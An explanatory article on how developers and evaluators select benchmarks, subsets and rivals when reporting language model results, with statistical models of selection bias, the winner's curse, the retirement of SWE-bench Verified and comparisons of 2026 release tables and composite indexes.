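# Cherry-picking benchmarks, tasks and subsets when reporting language model results

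## How choosing results after seeing them changes a comparison

People compare language models mostly by giving them tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A subset is part of a benchmark, such as MMLU's mathematics questions, reported in place of the whole. A suite is a set of benchmarks run together on every model being compared. GLUE, an early suite described in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026), combines nine older tests and averages their scores into one number, called a composite index.

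A company that announces a model usually publishes a release table comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals. Google's table for Gemini 3 ranked the model first on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Many of the scores in such tables are self-reported, meaning that the model's own developer measured them. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark.

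Cherry-picking means choosing which results to report after seeing them, because they favor one model. A developer that commits in January to testing its March model only on coding is not cherry-picking, because it cannot yet know the results, though such a narrow comparison may be useless. A developer that cuts a finished table from thirty rows to the ten best-known benchmarks is not cherry-picking either, because it did not choose them to favor its own model. Leech and colleagues list cherry-picking in *Questionable practices in machine learning* (2024).

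### The forms it takes

The simplest form of cherry-picking is leaving out a benchmark. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the main result tables of four 2026 releases for scores on seven long-text benchmarks and found none of the 28 possible scores. The tables did include 20 of the 28 possible scores on seven coding and agent benchmarks.

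Reporting only a subset of one benchmark can change a comparison in the same way. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU against 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, so a table with only those subjects would have reversed the order. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes a worse variant, in which a paper reports a subset's score under the benchmark's name without saying that it is a subset or how it was chosen. Selection is even easier with a suite such as GLUE, where a developer can run all nine tests and report only the four that came out well.

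Dates offer another choice. Mathematics competitions set new problems every year, and each year's paper makes a separate test. Among the same four 2026 releases, two gave scores on the 2026 edition of AIME, a US school competition, one used a different 2026 competition, and one gave AIME scores from 2024 and 2025, only for an early version of its model. A reader cannot line the four up. (This need not be suspicious. Newer problems are less likely to have leaked into the training data, which is a decent reason to prefer them.)

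The developer also chooses which competing models to include. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus's 86.8% on MMLU with 86.4% for GPT-4, but the GPT-4 figure dated from March 2023. By the time Anthropic made this comparison, OpenAI was offering GPT-4 Turbo, which Chan found scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both.

None of these examples proves cherry-picking, because outsiders can see which results a developer published but rarely which tests it ran or when it decided what to report. A developer may also leave out a score for innocent reasons, such as cost or saturation, which is when leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Several top models now exceed 90% on MMLU, and developers have started to drop it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) treats missing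 scores as often deliberate reporting choices rather than evidence of poor results, but adds that developers may have strategic reasons too. Chan, who criticizes the companies harshly, also grants that exaggeration need not be deliberate.

Cherry-picking differs from testing several versions of a model and publishing the best score, though people sometimes confuse the two. In the second case, the benchmark stays fixed and the model varies. Meta's Llama 4 is the usual example. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as admitting that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Training a model on the test questions is another separate fault because it makes the score itself wrong, whereas a cherry-picked table can consist entirely of accurate scores. A held-out test set, whose questions or answers stay private, therefore protects against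 memorized answers but not against cherry-picking.

### What selection can do, in numbers

Suppose a developer runs its own model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and each model has a 50% chance of leading on any given benchmark, independently of the rest. The developer wants to publish a table of five benchmarks that its model wins. The number of wins follows a binomial distribution, so the developer has a 99.4% chance of getting at least five. The rival's developer has the same chance, and both can usually publish such a table from the same data. A weaker model that leads on each benchmark with probability 0.3 still gets at least five wins 76% of the time.

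The two chances depend heavily on the assumption that benchmark results are independent. That assumption is false, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the extreme case, where one model wins on every benchmark or on none, the chances fall from 99.4% to 50% and from 76% to 30%.

A more realistic formula for the score gap on benchmark i, the promoted model's score minus the rival's, is g + e_i. The term g is the same on every benchmark, while e_i is the part specific to benchmark i and has mean zero and standard deviation t. Selecting favorable benchmarks can therefore inflate the reported gap only through e_i.

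Suppose g = −1, so the promoted model is worse by a point on average. Suppose also that there are 20 benchmarks and that the e_i are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation t = 3. A table of all 20 would show an average gap of about −1. But the five largest of 20 normal draws lie, on average, 1.21 standard deviations above the mean, so the best five gaps average −1 + 1.21 × 3, or about +2.6 points, and the weaker model appears to lead. If the developer reports the best ten instead, the average gap is still about +1.3.

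The same formula, g + 1.21t, covers other cases:

| Common gap g | Best five of 20, t = 0.5 | Best five of 20, t = 1 | Best five of 20, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| −1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| −5 | −4.4 | −3.8 | −1.4 |

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results does less damage when the benchmarks are strongly correlated. Little is then peculiar to each benchmark, so t is small and the best five look much like the other fifteen. The risk is greatest when the models are nearly equal, because g is small and even a modest t can reverse which model appears ahead. With t = 3, a table of one model's best five benchmarks will, on average, show it ahead of a rival unless the rival's real lead is more than 3.6 points.

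Published correlations give some idea of t, though probably an optimistic one. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean of 0.79 for 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. These figures suggest that the choice of benchmark has a limited effect, but the samples mix old and new models, which raises the correlations because new models beat old ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may agree less when ranking models released close together. When Zhu removed the trend with release date from every score, the share of common variance explained by the leading factor fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a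 mean correlation of 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among models from September 2024 on, but the later group has only four models, so the drop is only suggestive.

The choice of benchmark can strongly affect which model looks best to a buyer comparing this season's releases. In a small example from *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

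The e_i are partly systematic. Epoch AI found a large component that all benchmarks share, which captures about half the variance in its data, and a smaller one of borderline significance. The smaller one separates Anthropic's Claude models, which are relatively strong at agent tasks and weak at vision and mathematics, from OpenAI's. A developer that knows its model's strengths and weaknesses can guess which benchmarks will favor that model before running any. A table based on such guesses is not cherry-picked by the definition above, but it also favors the developer's model.

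### How often a choice of tests changes the winner

Outside language modelling, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) counted how many forecasting methods could be made to rank first by choosing which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, they ran thirteen methods for predicting series such as tourist numbers or road traffic, seven classical and six neural networks, on a collection of standard datasets. They then ranked the methods on progressively larger subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets that made each method look best.

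Choosing which four datasets to report, the number most studies in that field use, could make 46% of the methods look best and 77% look like one of the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a selection of five datasets could make either rank first overall. The rank of ETS, a classical method, varied much less.

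These percentages describe what an author could do and are not evidence that any author did it. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" more loosely, to cover choosing too few datasets at random as well as deliberately. Their result is older and is not about language models.

The nearest equivalents for language models measure something slightly different. *Position* (Oh, 2026) took pairs of models from public leaderboards and calculated how many tasks one would have to delete to reverse their order. Deleting a fifth of the tasks or fewer was enough for about 35% of pairs among the top 20 models on MMLU, and for a similar share among the top 20 on LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. On a forecasting leaderboard, the share was 57% or 75%, depending on the error measure. Rankings of language models are more stable than those of forecasting methods, so the 46% figure is probably too pessimistic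 for language models, although a third of pairs is still a lot.

Two details in Oh's results fit the common-gap model. On MMLU, comparisons among the top ten models, which are the ones that matter in announcements, were the most likely to fail at least one of Oh's tests for a solid lead. Also, a model with a small lead on nearly every task kept its place, while a model with a larger average lead from a few outlying tasks could lose it. Whether a lead holds up depends on g relative to t, and t can't be determined from an average score alone.

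In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Dropping MMLU-Pro moved the leading model to fourth place, even though MMLU-Pro ranks models almost exactly as another benchmark in the suite does (correlation 0.96). When they kept only three benchmarks, five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. They also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the composite index. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models ranked first in at least one draw.

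Twenty-three out of 4,576, or half a percent, can't be fairly compared with 46%. Most of those models are too weak for any choice of benchmarks to make them look good, and random weights are much less effective at favoring a model than a deliberate search for the most flattering subset. In their data, which benchmarks went into the index mattered more than how they were weighted.

Small subsets leave the most room for cherry-picking. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that ten-question subsets of BBH, a reasoning benchmark, could not reliably rank two models unless their scores on the full benchmark differed by almost 15 points. A developer that tries enough subsets of that size will find one that favors its model.

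### The winner's curse

Part of every e_i is sampling luck. A benchmark of 500 tasks is a sample from all the tasks its makers might have written. A model that would solve 80% of all those tasks will typically score about 1.8 points above or below 80% on a sample of 500, and about 5.7 points above or below on a sample of 50. A t of 3 is therefore a reasonable assumption.

This luck biases rankings even when nobody selects what to report. The top model on a leaderboard is there partly because of its ability and partly because of luck, so its score overstates its ability on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this bias by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models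 on each sample. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark, then rescaled that excess to the full number of tasks. As a check, they ranked models on one half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, correcting for the estimated bias cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

On the full benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

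On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the leaders from eleven other entries.

The winning model's score is inflated even when an operator runs every model on every task and reports every score. Keeping the questions private does not help, because the bias comes from the sampling of tasks. Selective reporting adds to this bias, and the correction does not remove the added part. A developer that reports its best five benchmarks out of twenty has selected partly for good luck, so its model's lead over a competitor should shrink on new tasks even if neither model has changed.

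## Developers choose what to report when they release a model

At present, the company that builds a model also decides which results and which rivals appear in its announcement.

### The case for developer choice

Developers build models for different uses, and a common list of tests can miss the use that matters. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.3 to work through long tasks with tools, so the table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* covers only agent tasks, long texts and coding. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to find and repair security holes, but CyberGym, the standard benchmark for finding them, covers only code in C and C++. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* therefore also reports results on an internal benchmark that spans 20 programming languages. That seems sensible, although nobody outside Google can check the reported success rate of over 70%.

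In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI said that benchmarks "don't tell the full story" and added results from customers. Thomson Reuters, for example, found that GPT-4.1 improved the accuracy of its legal assistant's multi-document reviews by 17% over GPT-4o. These tests are close to real use, but outsiders can't repeat them, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

Developers can also answer that an announcement is only a summary. They often publish a longer system card or model card too, with test results and safety findings, including unflattering ones. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* disclosed that safety performance in languages other than English had declined slightly since the previous version. The announcement mentioned improved resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the model's input, but did not mention the decline.

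Fuller results help only the readers who find them. Google's announcement put Gemini 3.8 Flash at 54.9% on HLE-Verified, a revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the model's score on the original exam as 45.4%, against 45.7% for its predecessor. That difference is too small to mean anything. The original exam has many doubtful answers, so Google had a legitimate reason to prefer the revision, but someone who read only the announcement would not learn that the new model scored no better than its predecessor on the original exam.

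### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best argument for letting developers choose which benchmarks to report is that benchmarks become unreliable, and somebody has to stop using them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The benchmark gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI had created it in 2024 with engineers who helped filter an older benchmark down to 500 tasks.

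OpenAI gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the first of which was faulty tests. The company audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, these rates do not apply to the other 362.

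The second reason was that the models' training data had included the answers. OpenAI first noticed this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact wording from the task description.

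A later score fits this account. If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on the 500-task benchmark would be 83.6%. But There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of mostly self-reported scores, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April 2026, which means the model passed at least 20 of the faulty tasks. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the hidden tests required, and in either case the top of the scale no longer measured ordinary repair work.

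The timing was also convenient for OpenAI, which has none of the six highest scores on the list. When it made its announcement, the best score was 80.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google had reported 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro four days earlier.

A developer that retires a benchmark because of its faults may still be doing so for convenience, since it might have looked for faults only in benchmarks where its models trail. Readers have more reason to trust the decision if the developer examines its other benchmarks just as hard. It would also help if the developer announced the decision before it had scores for its next model, or kept publishing results on the old benchmark for another release or two so that readers could see what difference dropping it makes.

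OpenAI does fairly well on the first test. It had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too, after the best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A developer that only wanted an easier comparison would have had little reason to publish this, unless it was also behind its competitors on SWE-Bench Pro.

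OpenAI does worse on timing. It had already been reporting SWE-Bench Pro for some months when it published the first audit, so an outsider can't tell whether the evidence or the switch came first. It also stopped reporting the old benchmark while Anthropic and Alibaba kept using it, so readers lost a score they could have compared. The retirement looks sound on balance, though a company with worse motives could have done much the same thing. The faults are specific enough for others to check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark as flawed.

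### Are the published scores accurate?

Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test the common suspicion that developers inflate the scores they report. It compared the published scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025, with the results of its own runs.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error |
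|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

No difference came close to statistical significance (the smallest p-value was 0.32), and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The Mistral figure came from an outside tester whose result Mistral endorsed, so it is not quite a self-report. Six of the other seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap across the seven is 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

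However, the check could miss modest inflation. The standard errors are two to three points, so the test would flag a score only if the developer overstated it by roughly four to six points. These errors mostly reflect which questions happen to be on the exam. Because both sides used the same questions, the real noise in the comparison is probably smaller than these standard errors imply. Still, the data rule out gross exaggeration on this benchmark, at least for the models Epoch AI chose.

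Epoch AI checked whether published results were correct, which doesn't show whether developers cherry-picked them. Accurate results can still be a flattering selection, and checking whether they are representative would require the unpublished results.

### What announcements contained in 2025

Nobody outside the companies has those unpublished results, so critics have studied the published ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the 231 benchmarks found in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth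 in 16%.

A reader who wants to compare two new models will often struggle to find a benchmark reported for both. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two releases picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about a fifth of the time.

The developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes categorized it as a reasoning benchmark. xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases, and Alibaba once listed it under "text". Relabeling lets a developer claim a strength in reasoning on the basis of a coding test.

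Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. More than half dated from 2025, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. A developer that designs a test around its model's strengths doesn't need to select results afterward. However, OpenAI's rivals eventually took the top scores on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created.

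Developers also kept reporting a benchmark after its faults were known. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that published research contradicted. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report. This weakens the argument that developers will reliably drop bad benchmarks, although a flawed test that every company reports may still be more useful than a sound one that only one company reports.

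None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias. Developers usually put such results in model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out because they wanted to study what companies advertise to the public. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, does have an alignment table, but only one of its six rows includes a rival's score.

Baack and colleagues could not see unreported results, so the fragmentation they found does not prove that developers chose which results to report after seeing them. Several innocent causes would produce the same pattern. The 139 releases include image, audio and video models, which have no reason to be tested on the same benchmarks as a coding model. Benchmarks also turn over quickly. Of those in the sample, 28.1% came out during 2025 itself, so a second developer had only a few months to adopt some of them. The 63.2% figure also gives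 an obscure benchmark the same weight as AIME, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is for the benchmarks people follow. The findings do show that developers had many opportunities to report selectively and that readers had few ways to notice.

(One author assigned all the benchmarks to categories, with the others reviewing the results, so the claims about labels are a little softer than the counts. One of the three had previously worked for Google DeepMind.)

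### A score on 477 of 500 tasks

Before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it reported scores on a subset of the benchmark for part of 2025. GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% covered 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI named the 23 omitted tasks, explained that their solutions "could not run on our infrastructure", and calculated that counting them all as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5. It omitted the same 23 tasks and gave the same reason in a footnote, but did not include the score with those tasks counted as failures.

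Anyone can work out the limits. Suppose a model scores s, as a fraction, on n of a benchmark's N tasks. It has solved sn tasks. Of the N − n missing tasks, it might have solved none or all, so its score on the full benchmark lies between

sn/N and (sn + N − n)/N.

On all 500 tasks, GPT-4.1 could have scored from 52.1% to 56.7% and GPT-5 from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks each would have solved. Both ranges are 4.6 points wide because the width is the share of tasks omitted, (N − n)/N, whatever the score. A model that scored 73% on all 500 tasks might have been ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. Epoch AI noted that such differences in the number of tasks were common. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI's own runs use 484.

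The missing tasks also affect the argument for retiring the benchmark. OpenAI cited a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months as a sign that progress had slowed. The first figure matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and the second is a score from Anthropic. On the full 500 tasks, the rise could have been between 4.8 and 9.4 points.

OpenAI was probably not cherry-picking. It published the list of omitted tasks, and it omitted the same ones in April and August, so it can't have picked them to suit GPT-5. The formula gives tight limits here only because the subset is nearly complete. If a developer reports a score on only half a benchmark, the full score could fall anywhere in a 50-point range, and the reader has to trust the developer's reason for choosing that half.

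### Four release tables from September 2026

Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, all within about a week. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, Muse Spark scored 75.4%, Astra 74.1%, Gemini 73.7% and Fable 67.4%.

These scores do not come from one controlled experiment, as Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Each company ran its own model and took many of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. The top three scores are also too close to rank. According to the technology site Tenten, DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so Muse Spark's lead over Gemini amounts to two tasks, while chance in which tasks are on the test could move a score by about four points either way.

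Google's general rule was to use the scores rivals had published for their own models. For DeepSWE it used the public leaderboard instead, and it took one rival's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, from Anthropic's announcement. Google had stated the same general rule in earlier documents, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. A standing rule makes it harder to pick the least flattering source for each rival. Meta drew on its own runs, leaderboards and rivals' announcements, and used the highest comparable figure for each rival, which is generous to them.

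OpenAI mostly didn't say where its figures came from. Marie noticed that its row for Humanity's Last Exam repeated three of Anthropic's numbers exactly. A row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line window, also repeated a block of Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's page now gives slightly different values for two of them, so the company seems to have revised the row. For one medical benchmark, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself and disclosed how.

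Reusing a published score is fine if both developers ran the benchmark the same way. Often they did not, so the same older model has very different scores in different tables.

| Older model and benchmark | Lower figure | Published by | Higher figure | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSWE | 73.7% | OpenAI | 74.0% | Google, Meta |
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 68.3% | Meta | 75.4% | Anthropic, Google |
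| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | Anthropic, OpenAI | 50.3% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 18.1% | OpenAI | 46.7% | Meta |

A 23-point gap for the same model can't come from a difference in ability. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the benchmark version, the scoring or the harness (the software, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses to run a model). Researchers once raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by improving only the harness, without changing the model.

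AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, shows how this misleads. Meta reported 49.6% for Muse Spark, eight points more than the 41.4% OpenAI reported for Astra, but the two companies used different setups. Both also listed Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.7 points above Muse Spark in Meta's table and 14.5 points below Astra in OpenAI's. If those gaps carry over from one setup to the other, Astra is well ahead of Muse Spark.

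Whether Astra or Opus 5 scores higher on OSWorld 2.0 depends on which company's figure for Opus 5 is used. OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5, both on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5, but OpenAI noted that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's use of the lower figure is defensible, though it also puts OpenAI's own model ahead.

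The companies also chose which models to show. OpenAI's tables omit Muse Spark 1.3, whose DeepSWE score was higher than Astra's. This may be simply because Meta had released the model only days before. In addition, Meta's best figures came from a "max reasoning" setting that customers could not yet use, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) adds that Meta was holding that version back for more safety work.

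Developers do publish some results in which their own models lose. Muse Spark trails at least one rival on six of the 11 benchmarks in Meta's table, including Meta's own internal test of following instructions. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 65.0% for Fable 5.1, and included an outside composite index on which Astra trails three Anthropic models. These results count against the crudest kind of cherry-picking, in which a developer reports only its wins. However, including a few losses also makes a table more persuasive, and they do not show which benchmarks each company ran and left out.

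## An outside evaluator chooses one suite for every model

An outside evaluator can avoid many of these problems by testing every model itself with the same suite, harness and benchmark weights. A developer then can't leave out the benchmarks where its model did badly, and nobody has to compare scores from different setups. Claude Opus 5, for example, would have one score on AutomationBench instead of the conflicting ones in the September tables. The evaluator may choose its tests badly, but its choice applies to every model, and it usually has no model of its own to sell.

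### How a suite is built

Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. For version 5, released on October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) first chose four domains (knowledge work, coding, science and a general category) and gave each a quarter of the weight. It then chose nine benchmarks to cover those domains. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the benchmarks and their weights.

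| Domain | Benchmark | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% | No |
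| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert academic questions) | 1,000 | 10% | No |

The benchmarks with private questions or answers add up to 60% of the weight.

The evaluator also decides which questions to keep. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in all five attempts. Those problems can't distinguish the seven models, but removing them widens the gaps between the models' scores. Suppose two models both solve the 30 easy problems and differ by seven on the rest. They are 10 points apart on the full benchmark (7/70) and 17.5 on the hard subset (7/40). At the same weight in an overall score, the hard subset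 therefore affects a comparison of leading models 1.75 times as much.

The evaluator also has to decide how much computation to allow. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its low effort setting and 58 at its maximum setting, which cost ten times as much per task.

Finally, the evaluator has to retire tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because of saturation and doubled the private share of the index to 40%. Version 5 then dropped SciCode, AA-LCR and GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight, 20%, in the version that Artificial Analysis described in June. By the end of October, none of the nine tests in the June version remained in the same form. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that AI companies have a clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to build meaningful tests of the best models.

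The timing of an update can also help or hurt particular models. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back changes during a run of major releases to keep the index stable.

### Weights decide close rankings

Suppose model A scores 60 and 40 on two tests, and model B scores 45 and 52. With equal weights, A leads by 50 to 48.5. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B leads by 49.2 to 48. If the first test has weight w, A's lead is 15w − 12(1 − w), so A is ahead only when w is above 12/27, or about 0.44. If one model won both tests, it would lead under any weights.

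Within a day of version 5's release, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's new model first with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. AA-Omniscience counts toward the index in two parts, 10% for correct answers and 5% for not hallucinating, which means admitting ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and Opus 5.5's was 50%. At a weight of 5%, that 39-percentage-point difference is worth almost two index points, so Opus 5.5 would probably have come first without this component. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance seems reasonable, but the choice of 5% is arbitrary.

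Google announced Carbon that same day, and *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) points out that the second sentence of the announcement cited Carbon's first place on version 5. Only selected users had access to the model until November 10, when Google opened it to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Since Google did not choose the tests, this first place is better evidence than one in Google's own table. But a developer whose model comes ninth can still leave the outside ranking out of its announcement.

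### Kimi K3.1 Pro falls from fourth to ninth

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came ninth on version 5 with 46 points. It had been fourth on version 4.3.2 with 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap between the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and the best closed model grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until November 4. The best model whose weights were already public scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

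Pearl linked the fall to the larger share of private tests, which make it harder to prepare a model on leaked questions. He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hsu, who instead attributed it to Chinese labs not prioritizing mathematics and science.

The published scores allow a rough breakdown of the new 12-point gap. Kimi trailed the leader, Opus 5.5, by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on CritPt. After weighting, these account for 3.1, 3.8 and 1.6 index points, or about 8.5 of the 12. That fits Hsu's explanation fairly well. Of the three benchmarks, only CritPt is private, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. FrontierCode, also private, probably added at least 2.7 points more, since the best open-weight model trailed Opus 5.5 by 18 points on it.

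However, this breakdown explains the size of the new gap, not why the old one was smaller. Artificial Analysis changed the topics, difficulty and privacy of the tests all at once, often within a single benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, was new, hard and private. Kimi might have fallen because it is weaker at science, because harder questions revealed a difference that easier ones did not, or because its training data included some of the older questions. Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time, for example by comparing scores on public and private questions with the same topics and difficulty.

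### No suite is neutral

One objection to a common suite is that it only moves the choice of tests to someone else. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that every benchmark contains a judgment about what matters, so a method can win because it happens to suit the accepted tests. They used the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, to rank the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with one another.

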